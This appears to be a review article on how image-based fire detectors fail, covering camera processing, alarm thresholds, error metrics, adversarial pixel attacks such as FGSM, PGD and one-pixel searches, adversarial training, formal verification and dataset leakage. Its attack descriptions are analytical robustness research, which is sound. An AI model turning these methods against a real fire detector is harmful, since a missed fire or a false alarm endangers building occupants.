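# Fragility of image-based fire detectors: pixel changes, unusual flame colours and pictures of fire

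## How a camera and a classifier detect fire

Image-based fire detection uses cameras and image-recognition software to find flames or smoke. The cameras are mounted in warehouses and car parks, over industrial plant, and on towers above forests. In most recent systems the software is a neural network, a model that learns to recognise fire from thousands of labelled pictures. A conventional ceiling sensor reacts only when smoke or heat reaches it. A camera avoids that delay, and *Video fire detection* (2013), a review of the field, puts the area that one steerable camera can cover at 100 square kilometres. However, a camera records only light, and sunsets, lamps and clouds can look much like fire in its images.

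*EdgeNeXt-Attn* (2026), which presents a compact fire classifier, describes how greatly conditions differ between forests and streets. Forest fires in aerial pictures often fill less than 2% of the image and are partly hidden by trees and smoke. Fires near a street camera fill much more of the image, but it may also contain tail-lights, neon signs and sunset reflections in windows.

### From the lens to the network

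The first step is exposure, in which the brightness of the scene, the shutter time and the electronic gain set the strength of the recorded signal. *On image sensor dynamic range utilized by security cameras* (2012) explains that a sensor covers only a limited range of brightness, so a camera loses detail in part of the scene when the scene's range is wider. A flame in a dark hall can therefore appear as a white patch with an orange rim.

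Each point on a typical camera sensor measures only red, green or blue, and the camera's processor fills in the missing values from neighbouring points. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes the usual next steps: white balance scales the three colours so that grey surfaces look grey under the light of the scene, a correction matrix converts the camera's own colours to a standard, and tone mapping reduces the range of brightness to suit a screen. Many cameras also sharpen the picture, according to *FreqAdapt* (2026), before they reduce it to 8 bits per colour and compress it as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail.

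The orange in a stored frame is therefore a calculated colour, and how it is calculated can affect a model's accuracy. In *RAWild*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on unprocessed sensor data and then shifted the exposure, colour temperature and bit depth. Accuracy fell sharply for all three. Their detectors looked for everyday objects, so the size of the drop can't be assumed to be the same for fire detectors, though colour is at least as useful for detecting fire.

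Most networks take images of a fixed, fairly small size, so the software shrinks or cuts the frame. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, ran two detectors at an input size of 640 pixels. At that size, a plume 10 pixels wide in a 3,072-pixel frame shrinks to about 2. To preserve small plumes, Dewangan, Pande and colleagues (2021), in *FIgLib & SmokeyNet*, reduced mountain-top frames only to 1,392 by 1,856 pixels. Their wildfire model, SmokeyNet, drops the top 352 rows, where clouds tend to cause false alarms, and cuts the rest into 45 overlapping squares of 224 by 224 pixels.

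### Types of model

A frame classifier gives one label to the whole image, for example fire, smoke or neither. An object detector draws a box around each fire or smoke region and gives each box a score. Mirrashid, Khoshbin and colleagues (2023) compare the two in *Attention-Based Spatio-Temporal Approach for Fire and Smoke Detection*. Frame classifiers need only one label per training image, but a single label can easily be wrong because a fire usually occupies a small part of the picture. Object detectors handle fires of different sizes, but training them requires someone to draw boxes around smoke, which has no definite edge. Used as a frame classifier, the *EdgeNeXt-Attn* model reached between 87.81% and 96.65% accuracy on four sets of fire images.

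Other models take in several frames, because flames flicker and smoke drifts while a street lamp stays still. SmokeyNet compares each frame with the previous one, taken about a minute earlier. *Obscured Wildfire Flame Detection by Spatio-temporal Analysis of Smoke Patterns* (2026) uses a sliding window of 20 frames to infer where flames burn behind smoke. In *Scrapping The Web For Early Wildfire Detection* (Lostanlen, Isla and colleagues, 2024), adding a sequence model to a one-frame detector raised the share of smoke it found in wildfire videos from 52.9% to 57.8%, with almost no loss of precision.

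General-purpose AI models that accept images also detect smoke better with a second frame. In *AI4Fire*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave six of these models single frames from mountain-top cameras, and they found smoke in 51% to 64% of the frames that contained it. With an earlier, smoke-free frame from the same camera, the range rose to 55% to 74%. Part of that gain was suspect because the time between the two frames indicated whether smoke was present. When the team made the gaps equal and hid the clock, the average gain was about 6 percentage points.

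A camera can detect a flame only in direct line of sight, but smoke may drift into view from behind an obstacle. According to FIA's *Video Fire Detection Systems* (2024), a guide from the British fire industry's trade association, the international specification for installing video fire detectors calls for a clear view of every potential flame source. But the specification allows designers to leave some space out of view if smoke from there will soon rise into the picture.

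Ide and Yang (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Wildfire Prediction Models*, say flame is considerably easier to detect than smoke. In Sandireddy's results, the ranking depends on the task. Both detectors in that study placed boxes around smoke more accurately than around fire, but they were more likely to miss an image that contained only smoke.

### Scores, thresholds and alarms

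The network outputs a score between 0 and 1. It resembles a probability, but a score of 0.8 need not mean that 80% of such images contain fire. An object detector may return several boxes, each with its own score, which the system has to turn into one decision. The usual rule takes the highest score. Another rule, called noisy-OR, combines the scores so that several weak boxes can produce a high result. For three boxes with scores *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃, it gives 1 − (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)(1 − *c*₃). If all three scores are 0.3, the usual rule gives 0.3 and noisy-OR gives about 0.66.

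The system reports a fire if the score reaches a threshold. A miss, or false negative, is a real fire that the system doesn't report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of a fire that doesn't exist. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and the right setting varies between models. Sandireddy tested the two detectors on the 4,306 test images of D-Fire, a public collection of fire, smoke and harmless scenes. At a threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the fire and smoke images and the other missed 8.4%. Reducing the miss rate to 5% required thresholds of about 0.28 and 0.42, respectively. Lostanlen and colleagues found that the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 0.19, depending on the dataset.

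No threshold catches every fire. Sandireddy found images, including one of a tiny fire on the horizon at sunset, for which a detector produced no box at all. Aiming for a 1% miss rate also raised false alarms to between 6.7% and 21.9% of harmless images.

A score above the threshold seldom triggers an alarm by itself. The system in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) is typical. It requires a score of 0.40 for fire and 0.55 for smoke, rejects boxes of implausible size, checks the colour, waits for the detection to persist over several frames, and suppresses repeat alerts from the same spot. Such checks can also reject real fires. On single D-Fire images, the score, size and colour checks cut false alarms from 19.4% to 8.9% but also cut detection from 89.7% to 53.6%. The colour check alone caused 54% of the rejections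 of real fire and smoke.

Installers can also mask parts of the view that cause nuisance alarms, but the detector then can't detect fire there. A person may review what the detector flags. In the forest system described in *Wildfire Smoke Detection System* (2023), staff on duty check each suspicious clip before the platform sends texts and voice calls to the people who investigate on site. In a building, the detector may send its alarm signal to the fire alarm panel.

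### Counting errors

Two ratios describe most of a detector's performance. They are calculated from the number of fires correctly reported (TP), false alarms (FP) and missed fires (FN).

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reports that are real.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real fires that the detector reports. The miss rate is 1 minus recall.

The false-positive rate is a different quantity from precision: it is the share of harmless images that trigger a report.

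Papers on object detectors usually report mean average precision, or mAP. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold traces a curve of precision against recall. The area under that curve is the average precision for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. One of Sandireddy's detectors scored 0.684 for fire and 0.807 for smoke at a required overlap of 0.5, which gives an mAP of about 0.75. A stricter version averages mAP over required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

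mAP is a poor guide to alarms. The same detector gave a randomly chosen fire or smoke image a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time. A misplaced box lowers mAP but still raises the alarm. Lostanlen and colleagues left mAP out for a related reason, namely that the outline of a smoke plume is partly a matter of opinion.

Small error rates matter because cameras produce so many frames. At one frame a second, a camera produces 86,400 a day, so a detector that wrongly reports fire in 0.1% of harmless frames would make about 86 false reports per camera per day. The ALERTCalifornia network has 699 camera sites, according to *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026). With one camera at each site and the same frame rate, the detector would make about 60,000 false reports a day across the network. At one frame a minute,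 the interval in the network that Lostanlen and colleagues drew on, the same error rate would produce between one and two false reports per camera per day.

Measured false-alarm rates can be well above 0.1%. At a threshold of 0.5, Sandireddy's two detectors raised false alarms on 0.7% and 0.9% of the harmless images, which would be roughly 600 and 780 a day at one frame a second. D-Fire includes many scenes chosen to be difficult, so a camera facing a blank wall should raise fewer. False alarms also come in clusters, because a lamp that triggers one frame may trigger the next thousand.

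The rarity of fire also lowers precision. Suppose a detector checks one frame per second from a camera that has fire in view for only ten minutes in a year. With 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, it correctly reports fire in 570 frames and wrongly reports it in about 31,500, so its precision is under 2%. On the D-Fire test images, more than half of which contain fire or smoke, the same detector would have a precision of 99.9%.

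### Three sources of error

Researchers often use the word "adversarial" for any input that makes a model fail. The word covers at least three kinds of input, which need different tests.

Some changes come from an attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines adversarial examples as samples that an attacker can get a model to assign to a class of their choice, often with a minimal change. For an image *x* with label *l*, Ide and Yang write the attacker's problem as finding the change *r* that maximises the model's error, Loss(*x* + *r*, *l*), while keeping the distance between *x* and *x* + *r* within a small limit ε. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) quickly approximates this change.

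Corruption is unintentional damage to an image, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests models against 15 synthetic corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Distribution shift is a difference between the training images and the images in use. For example, a model trained on sunny hillsides may struggle with rain. A workable rule is to call a degraded image of a familiar scene corruption and a clear image of an unfamiliar scene shift, but papers draw the line differently. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* treats corruption as a kind of shift, and *EasyRobust* (2025) puts both under "non-adversarial" robustness. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) counts weather and lighting as shift but sensor damage as noise.

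Ide and Yang state the attacker's problem, but they test smoke detectors with random noise and pasted pictures of clouds so that one procedure can serve any type of model. These tests are useful, but they don't include a search for the most damaging change. A detector that survives random noise may still fail against a much smaller change computed to fool it.

Pixel changes are therefore an attack if someone chose them to mislead the model, and corruption if they come from a cheap sensor or a poor connection. Occlusion, where a pillar, a tree or smoke hides part of the fire, is usually closest to corruption, although an intruder could block the view on purpose. Rare flame colours are a distribution shift, because the fire is real and the image is undamaged, but the training images included few fires like it. Depicted fires, such as a painting or a film on a screen, are also a shift, because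 the flame may look familiar but, unlike those in the training images, it isn't burning anything. Showing the camera such a picture to set off the alarm is an attack.

People disagree about which of these dangers should guide testing. Some think detectors must withstand deliberately chosen pixel changes. Others think unfamiliar scenes cause more failures than attackers do. A third group thinks tests should judge the whole alarm system, including its repeated frames, other sensors and human checks, rather than the classifier alone. These groups seldom argue with each other directly, so their disagreement shows mainly in what they choose to test.

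## The view that detectors must withstand deliberately chosen pixel changes

Some researchers hold that a fire detector should be tested against the most damaging pixel changes anyone can find. They argue that people asleep in a building rely on it to wake them, and a single miss can kill them however well it worked on other nights. Averaging errors over a test collection hides this risk because it assumes that errors happen by chance, when an attacker can cause them deliberately. An arsonist who wants a fire to go unnoticed, or a burglar who wants a false alarm to empty a building, needs only one change that works, even if many others would fail.

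The argument also holds when nobody is attacking the detector. If no pixel change up to a given size can make a detector miss a particular fire, then changes within that limit caused by sensor noise, compression or a bad cable can't either. A test with random noise covers only the noise samples the testers drew, whereas a worst-case guarantee covers every change up to its stated size, whatever the cause.

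*veriFIRE* (Amir, Freund and colleagues, 2022) describes an airborne wildfire detector from the company Elbit Systems. The team judged statistical testing inadequate on its own because clients may want some behaviour to be guaranteed. For example, a detector that finds a small fire in a scene should always find a stronger fire in the same scene. But the team also observed that potential clients had limited interest in proofs that a detector withstands slight pixel changes. This counts against the view in its plain form, because these clients cared about the worst case among changes that a real fire goes through.

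### Searching for the most damaging change

*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, a 2020 paper on defences, writes the attacker's problem in a general form:

max L(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), over all *δ* in *S*.

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, *f* the model and *δ* the change. The loss, L, measures the model's error. *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, usually all those that shift each pixel value by at most ε, the perturbation budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the camera stores 256 levels per colour, ε = 1/255 allows each value to move one level up or down.

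Nobody can try every change in that set, because a small colour image has about 150,000 pixel values and even three options for each (up, down or unchanged) give too many combinations. Attackers instead use the gradient, which shows how quickly the loss would rise or fall as each pixel value increases. Training a network uses nearly the same calculation, so standard software does it quickly.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM, which uses the gradient once:

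*δ* = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(*f*(*x*), *y*)).

One way to alter an image is to raise each pixel value by a fixed amount, ε, if that increases the network's loss, and lower it by ε if it doesn't. In one test, a network mislabelled 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The gradient is accurate only near the original image, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each:

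*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(*f*(*x*ₜ), *y*))).

The symbol Π means that if a pixel value has moved more than ε from its original value, the program moves it back to that limit. Attackers often start from a random point within the limit and may repeat the search from several such points. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that PGD is nearly as strong as any gradient-based attack can be. PGD has since become the standard benchmark for defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

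A detector that fails under FGSM is certainly fragile at the perturbation budget tested, but one that passes may still fail under PGD.

Both methods need the gradient, so the attacker normally needs the network's structure and all its weights, which makes this a white-box attack. Ide and Yang object that such attacks require separate work for each model, which is laborious in a field where designs change quickly. A manufacturer testing its own product already has the access it needs. An outsider has to steal the weights or compute the pixel changes on a similar network and hope that they also fool the target. They often do in image classification, and the outsider is helped by the fact that many developers start from the same few public networks.

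Other attacks don't need the gradient. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used only the probabilities a model gives for each label. They also set a different limit, allowing the attacker to change only one pixel, but to any colour. Their program starts with 400 candidates, each with a position and a colour. In each round it combines existing candidates into 400 new ones, runs the model on them, and keeps a new candidate only if it works better than the one it would replace. The search stops after at most 100 rounds, or roughly 40,000 runs of the model for one image.

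Changing one pixel fooled networks on between 22.6% and 35.2% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures 32 pixels wide, depending on the network. The attack succeeded on 64% to 73% of images in a version of the collection that included blurred, rotated and otherwise damaged pictures, though it was also less restricted there. On photographs 227 pixels wide, the success rate was 16%. These tests used different networks, so picture size may not explain the whole difference. Still, an image 640 pixels square contains 409,600 pixels, so changing just one is probably a minor danger to a fire detector that takes images of that size. A camera that sends out only an alarm signal, without probabilities, also gives this kind of search much less information.

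### How invisible changes add up

A much simplified classifier shows why a change of one brightness level can matter. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the products to get a raw score *z*, and converts *z* to a probability of fire, *p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 inputs. In this example, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and ε is one brightness level, 1/255.

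The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one. A single change moves the score by only 0.01/255, or about 0.00004. But all of them push in the same direction, so the total is

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

A fire probability of 95% corresponds to a raw score of about 2.94. Subtracting 5.9 gives −2.96, or a probability of about 5%. Changing each pixel value by no more than one level is therefore enough to reverse the detector's result.

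Now let chance decide whether each value goes up or down. Most of the effects cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The probability stays within about 0.1 percentage points of 95%. The chosen change is therefore 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as powerful as a typical random change of the same size. Random changes would have to be 388 levels to have the same effect, but a pixel value can change by at most 255. For an input 640 pixels square, the ratio rises to about 1,100.

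*Ten years after ImageNet*, a review of deep learning, gives the largest possible change in a linear model's score as ε times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs. The damage in the example therefore depends on the assumed weights. If they were a tenth as large, the same attack would lower the probability only from 95% to about 91%, though the ratio of 388 would stay the same.

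Real networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how far this arithmetic explains their failures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear models. Many networks consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined together, and this explanation requires an image and its FGSM version to lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that they lay on different pieces. Moving in the FGSM direction also crossed between pieces more often than moving in a random direction. The arithmetic therefore shows how tiny changes can add up, but it can't be used to predict how far a particular fire detector's accuracy will fall.

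### Attacks on models that recognise fire

A 2025 study in the journal *Sensors* measured this drop in accuracy for a model that classifies individual frames. The model combines MobileNetV2, a compact network suited to small devices, with channel attention, which strengthens the internal signals most useful for recognising flames and smoke. The researchers used 3,000 images, split equally between fire, smoke and neither, and kept 300 for testing. Accuracy was 95% on the unaltered images and 41% on those altered with FGSM.

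The number of correct labels fell from about 285 to about 123, or 41% of the 300 test images. Guessing would get 100 right, or 33%. With so few images, the 41% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the attacked model did little better than guessing. Only 37% of the images it labelled as fire showed fire.

The study does not give the ε it used, which makes the result hard to interpret. Such a drop at 1/255 would mean that invisible changes can disable the classifier, whereas at 50/255 the images would look visibly damaged and some loss of accuracy would be unsurprising. The researchers also did not report a comparison with random changes of the same size, which would separate the effect of choosing the direction from the effect of degrading the picture. The result does establish that the model is fragile at some ε, and because FGSM takes only one step, PGD could well have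 lowered accuracy further at the same ε.

Accuracy over three classes also differs from an alarm's miss rate. A fire image labelled as smoke counts as an error, but either label would raise the alarm. People in the building would care about how many fire and smoke images the attacked model labelled as harmless, but the study does not report this number.

The researchers also used a method called LIME to examine what the model relied on. LIME hides different parts of an image, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula that estimates how much each part contributed. The resulting maps mostly highlighted flames in unaltered images, but after the attack the highlights moved towards the background and the edges of the picture.

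Such maps can reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong part of a scene, such as a fire engine instead of the fire. They are weaker evidence about why an attack works. FGSM alters every pixel, and in most pictures the background has more pixels than the flame, so one would expect a shift towards the background even if the model had no special weakness there. The maps also cover only selected example images, and LIME's simple formula only approximates the network near each one. They can't show how small a change would have been enough, or whether other images would fail in the same way.

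The researchers did not try any defence. They proposed future work on adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images as well as ordinary ones.

Kose and Zhou (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Aerial Disaster Recognition*, did report their budgets. They trained ResNet-50, a larger and widely used network, to sort aerial pictures into fire, flood, earthquake damage and normal scenes. The model is not a dedicated fire detector, though a quarter of its images show fire. They used 1,000 images per class and tested on 100 of each. The model correctly classified 93.25% of unaltered images.

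They then ran PGD with budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, five step sizes, and 10, 20 or 30 steps. Accuracy fell to between 21% and 31%, where guessing would give 25%. Most of the drop occurred at the smallest budget, 4/255, which Kose and Zhou describe as nearly imperceptible. Accuracy at that budget was between 28% and 31%, and quadrupling the budget lowered it by at most another 9 points.

The pattern across settings is consistent with how PGD works. With ten steps of 0.001, all three budgets gave exactly 31%, and those steps can change a pixel value by at most 0.01, which is less than the smallest budget. However, undefended networks often fall close to zero under PGD at these budgets, so the attack may not have been at full strength, and the true worst case is probably below 21%.

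Both teams attacked models they had built themselves, with full access to the weights. Neither tested whether a change computed on one network would fool another, though Kose and Zhou list this as future work. Both teams also altered stored image files, so their results apply to an attacker who can edit the images that reach the model, but not to someone who can only stand in front of the camera.

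### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the usual defence. Madry and colleagues expressed it as a contest between two searches:

min over θ of the average of [ max L(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*), over all *δ* in *S* ].

The inner search finds the most damaging change for each training image. The outer search adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss on the altered images. In practice, the developer attacks the current model, adds the altered images to the training set with their correct labels, and updates the weights. The developer then repeats the process, because the updated model has different weak points.

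This makes training slow. With ten PGD steps, each attacked image needs ten extra gradient calculations before the model can train on it. The finished network is the same size and runs at the same speed as before, so the camera needs no extra computing power.

Kose and Zhou retrained their network on half ordinary and half attacked images. Its accuracy under the same range of PGD settings rose from 21–31% to 75–87%.

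| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 93.25% | 91% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 21% to 31.25% | 75% to 87.2% |
| Fire images recognised (recall) | 98 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Precision for fire | 84% | 90% |

The accuracies measured under attack should be read with some caution. With 400 test images, every accuracy should be a multiple of 0.25%. All the results for the undefended model are, but several results after retraining, such as 86.1% and 84.1%, are not. They may be averages over some of the 30 trained models, but the paper doesn't explain them. If the PGD attack was weak, the figures also overstate the protection. The models were trained and tested against the same kind of attack, so the results can't show how they would handle another kind. Adversarial training sometimes fits a model closely to one attack and leaves it vulnerable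 to others.

Retraining lowered overall accuracy on ordinary images by just over 2 points, but accuracy on fire images fell further. The retrained model failed to recognise 8 of the 100 unaltered fire images, while the original had missed 2. With so small a sample, chance may account for part of the difference. Still, missing four times as many ordinary fires would be hard to justify for the sake of resisting an attack that may never happen.

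By a rough calculation, the retrained model is more accurate overall only if more than about 4% of the images it receives are under attack. Kose and Zhou don't report how much protection fire images gained, but if they gained as much as the average image, retraining would reduce the total number of unrecognised fires only if more than about one fire in ten coincided with a pixel attack. No evidence suggests that such attacks are anywhere near that common.

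Supporters of worst-case testing reply that counting all fires equally brings back the average they reject, since an arsonist would attack the detector precisely when the fire was most dangerous. They also argue that some of the extra misses may come from a shift in the model's threshold for labelling a scene as fire, not from a loss of ability to tell fires from other scenes. Retraining also cut the number of other scenes labelled as fire from about 19 to about 10. Lowering the threshold might recover some of the missed fires while bringing back some of those false alarms. Kose and Zhou did not test this, so it remains uncertain how much retraining would harm a fire detector.

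### Proving that no harmful change exists

An attack such as PGD can reveal a weakness but can't rule one out, because a better search might find a harmful change that it missed. Formal verification aims to determine by calculation whether such a change exists. An engineer gives a program called a verifier three things: the network, a range of inputs and a property that the output should have. The verifier looks for an input in that range that breaks the property. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time without an answer.

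The proof for the linear classifier above takes one line. No change within 1/255 can move the raw score by more than 5.9, so any image that scores above 5.9, a fire probability of about 99.7%, will stay above 50% under every such change. Real networks are harder to verify because they contain switching units. A common type, the ReLU, passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. Each unit whose input could be positive or negative within the allowed range of images creates two cases to check, and 40 such units can create more than a trillion combinations. Verifiers reduce the work by calculating upper and lower limits for each unit's input. If the input can't fall below zero anywhere in the range, only one case remains for that unit.

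The *veriFIRE* project, a collaboration between Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has applied this method to wildfire detection. Infra-red sensors on an aircraft record heat radiation instead of visible colour. One network picks out suspicious spots. A second receives small crops around each spot from an earlier frame and the current one, and outputs the score that the system compares with its alert threshold.

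In 2022, Amir and colleagues defined local consistency, the property they wanted to prove about the second network. It requires that the score not fall when the fire in a given scene becomes stronger. They also defined global consistency, which would require the same for every possible fire in every possible scene, but they had not yet proved either property.

Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, reported the first large set of results. They tested a slightly weaker property than the original one. An early fire seen from far away is smaller than one pixel, so they could model it as a heat pattern *t* added to a background *b*. They required that

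*f*(*b* + α*t*) ≥ *f*(*b* + *t*), for every α from 1 to 2.

A fire up to twice as intense as the original must score at least as high. The score may fall from one higher intensity to the next, as long as it never drops below the original fire's score.

This property is much easier to check than resistance to all small pixel changes. The crop has 25 by 25 pixels in each of two frames, or 1,250 values, but only the intensity α can vary. The team added a layer in front of the network that turns α into a complete image, so they could use an existing verifier. In the attacker's formula, this replaces the 1,250-dimensional set *S* with a single line through it.

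They checked 2,011 pairs of background and fire pattern. The verifier proved the property for 1,134 of them (56%). For the other 877 (44%), it found a counterexample in which a more intense fire received a lower score than a weaker one. Each pair took less than about five minutes to check.

These counterexamples show that the network lacks a property that clients had reason to want, but they are not necessarily missed fires. A score that falls slightly but stays above the threshold still triggers the alert, and the paper does not report how large the falls were.

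A second experiment is more directly relevant to missed fires. Each sensor blurs a distant fire slightly differently because of small manufacturing differences. Refaeli and colleagues asked whether the score would stay above the alert threshold for every realistic combination of four quantities: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within a pixel, the amount of blur, and the intensity. The manufacturer's formula for blur was too complicated for the verifier, so the team trained a small additional network to approximate it. The network's errors were below the sensor's noise level, but the team has not yet verified this additional network.

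The verifier proved the property for 548 backgrounds, found counterexamples for 212, and reached no answer within four hours for the remaining 1,251. (The paper gives the number of backgrounds as 1,698 in one place and 2,011 in another, and the outcomes add up to 2,011.) In each counterexample, the model gave a realistic fire a score below the alert threshold. These failures occurred for about one background in ten, and the unresolved cases may contain more. Finding a failure took 44 seconds on average, while proving that none existed took more than two hours.

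Those failures come from ordinary optics rather than an attacker, and they support the general argument for examining the worst case. They also suggest that many attack studies give too little weight to the choice of *S*. A set of all small pixel changes includes patterns that no lens or fire would produce, whereas blur and intensity vary on every flight. When Elbit's engineers find a counterexample involving blur or intensity, they can look for the background texture or fire pattern that caused it and add similar cases to the training data.

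Size remains the main obstacle to wider use of these proofs. The network that Refaeli and colleagues checked has 92,481 adjustable parameters. MobileNetV2 has about 3.5 million and ResNet-50 about 25 million, and both usually take an image with 150,528 values. Letting four quantities vary instead of one already left most cases unresolved. Each proof also covers only one background, so it gives no guarantee for a hillside that was not among the recordings.

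## The view that unfamiliar scenes cause more failures than attackers

Some researchers regard unfamiliar scenes as a greater danger than pixel attacks. A pixel attack requires someone with a motive, technical skill and access to the images that reach the detector. Every new installation brings scenery, lighting and fires that the developers never photographed, and the detector may fail on these without any attack.

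Unfamiliar scenes can reduce accuracy as much as an attack can. The FGSM attack left the MobileNetV2 fire classifier doing little better than guessing. In *FLAME 3 Dataset*, Hopkins, O'Neill and colleagues (2024) trained a model on more than 50,000 drone images and tested it on unaltered images from two places it had not seen. It scored 45.58%, below the 50% that guessing would give.

The number of failures also depends on how often each danger arises. Even an attack that always worked would cause few missed fires if attackers were rare, whereas a detector that is unreliable in unfamiliar scenes could fail wherever someone installs it. This part of the case is an inference, because the tests that support it measure accuracy on stored images, not failures in service.

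### Shortcut learning

Training rewards a network for separating fire images from other images, whatever features it uses. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if it links the label to something irrelevant to the task. A model that relies on such a correlation has learned a shortcut. The usual example is a collection of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a model can score well by recognising the water. Other spurious correlations come from how people gathered the images. For example, a signature may appear mainly on pictures of one type of bird.

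If every fire in a training set burns on red soil and every harmless picture shows green fields, a model that uses only the soil makes no training errors, so training does little to make it learn about flames. It will then miss a fire in a green field. Orange may also be a shortcut if nearly all the training flames are orange, and a model trained without painted fires labelled as harmless has no examples from which to learn how they differ from real ones.

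In *TExplain* (2023), researchers covered a bird with background from the same photograph, and the classifier still labelled the image "bird", apparently because of the remaining branches. A developer could check a fire detector for a similar shortcut by covering the flames with a piece of the surrounding forest. If the fire score stays high, the model is relying on the forest.

### Near-duplicate frames

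A shortcut goes unnoticed if the test images share the scenery of the training images. This happens easily with video because neighbouring frames are almost identical. If a developer assigns frames to training and testing at random, most test frames will have a close copy in the training set. Hopkins and colleagues found that models trained on the older FLAME 1 and FLAME 2 collections scored 99.86% and 100% on randomly held-back frames, but 50.70% and 45.58% at new sites. They attribute the drop to memorised backgrounds, such as soil colours and vegetation.

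*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of pictures of data-centre hardware, provides a way to measure the problem. Software gives each image a 64-bit code, called a perceptual hash, which is similar for pictures that look alike. It groups images whose codes differ from that of a central image by at most 6 bits. The leakage rate is then

L = test images with a group mate in the training set / all test images.

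A random split gave a leakage rate of 75%. Keeping each group entirely on one side reduced it to zero.

Leakage matters because a model can classify a near-duplicate correctly by memorizing the training image. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), which studies computer programs converted into pictures, models correctly classified between 94.1% and 100% of the test images that had a near-duplicate in training. If a fire classifier got 98% of such images right but only 60% of the others, its accuracy on a test set with 75% leakage would be 88.5%.

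*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) added leaked driving scenes to a clean test in steps. Each of the first two steps raised both mAP and the F1 score by more than 12%, and later steps added no more than 5%. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only if both are high. The effect may differ in size for fire images, and the gap that Hopkins and colleagues measured also reflects how difficult the new scenery is.

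The remedy is to split the data by video, fire or camera before extracting frames. *Toward Generalizable Deep Learning Based Peatland Fire Detection via Walsh Hadamard Transform* (2026) splits by video, and *Detecting Wildfire Smoke Onset from Fixed View Camera Networks* (Muksimova and Umirzakova, 2026) splits by fire and by camera. Separate collections can also overlap, since many draw on the same websites and camera networks. *DSF-YOLO* compares perceptual hashes across its sources to remove shared pictures.

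### Training on one collection and testing on another

In *Fire and Smoke Datasets in 20 Years*, Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this kind. They trained ResNet-50 separately on 11 fire collections and tested each model on all 11. Averaging their results gives 96.7% accuracy on images from the collection a model was trained on and 56.2% on images from the others. Accuracy was below 50% in 46 of the 110 cross-collection tests.

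The size of a collection did not determine how well a model trained on it performed on the other collections. The model trained on FLAME 2, which has 53,451 frames from a single location, averaged 46% on the others. The highest average, 77%, came from the model trained on FIRE, which has only 999 pictures from many places on the internet.

Some of the published numbers can't be right. The model trained on FLAME 1 supposedly had 23.95% accuracy on the BoWFire image collection, with 100% precision and 92% recall. But a model that raises no false alarms and finds 92% of fires must label at least 92% of the images correctly. In many other tests, precision is 100% and accuracy equals recall, which is possible only if every test image showed fire. If so, the FLAME 3 model's 19.4% accuracy on the FiSmo collection means that it missed about four fires in five. The averages are still good evidence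 of a large drop, but its exact size is uncertain.

Different labels can also lower a score. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) warns that a sensible answer may count as an error because another collection defines its categories differently. For example, Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues tested a model that outlines regions of an image. Its overlap with the correct regions fell from 88% on FLAME 1, where the regions are fire, to 26% on a collection where they are burned ground, so even a model that outlined every flame perfectly would fail the second test.

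Their object detectors' performance fell less on unfamiliar collections. Across five collections, mAP at a required overlap of 0.5 averaged about 57% on the collection a model was trained on and 42% on the others. Some classifiers also perform well on new pictures. *Edge-Based Autonomous Fire and Smoke Detection Using MobileNetV2* reports 94.2% accuracy on DeepFire, a separate collection of forest pictures. But DeepFire's pictures come from search engines, so some may also appear in other collections. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues' results on DeepFire ranged from 18% to 98%, depending on the training collection.

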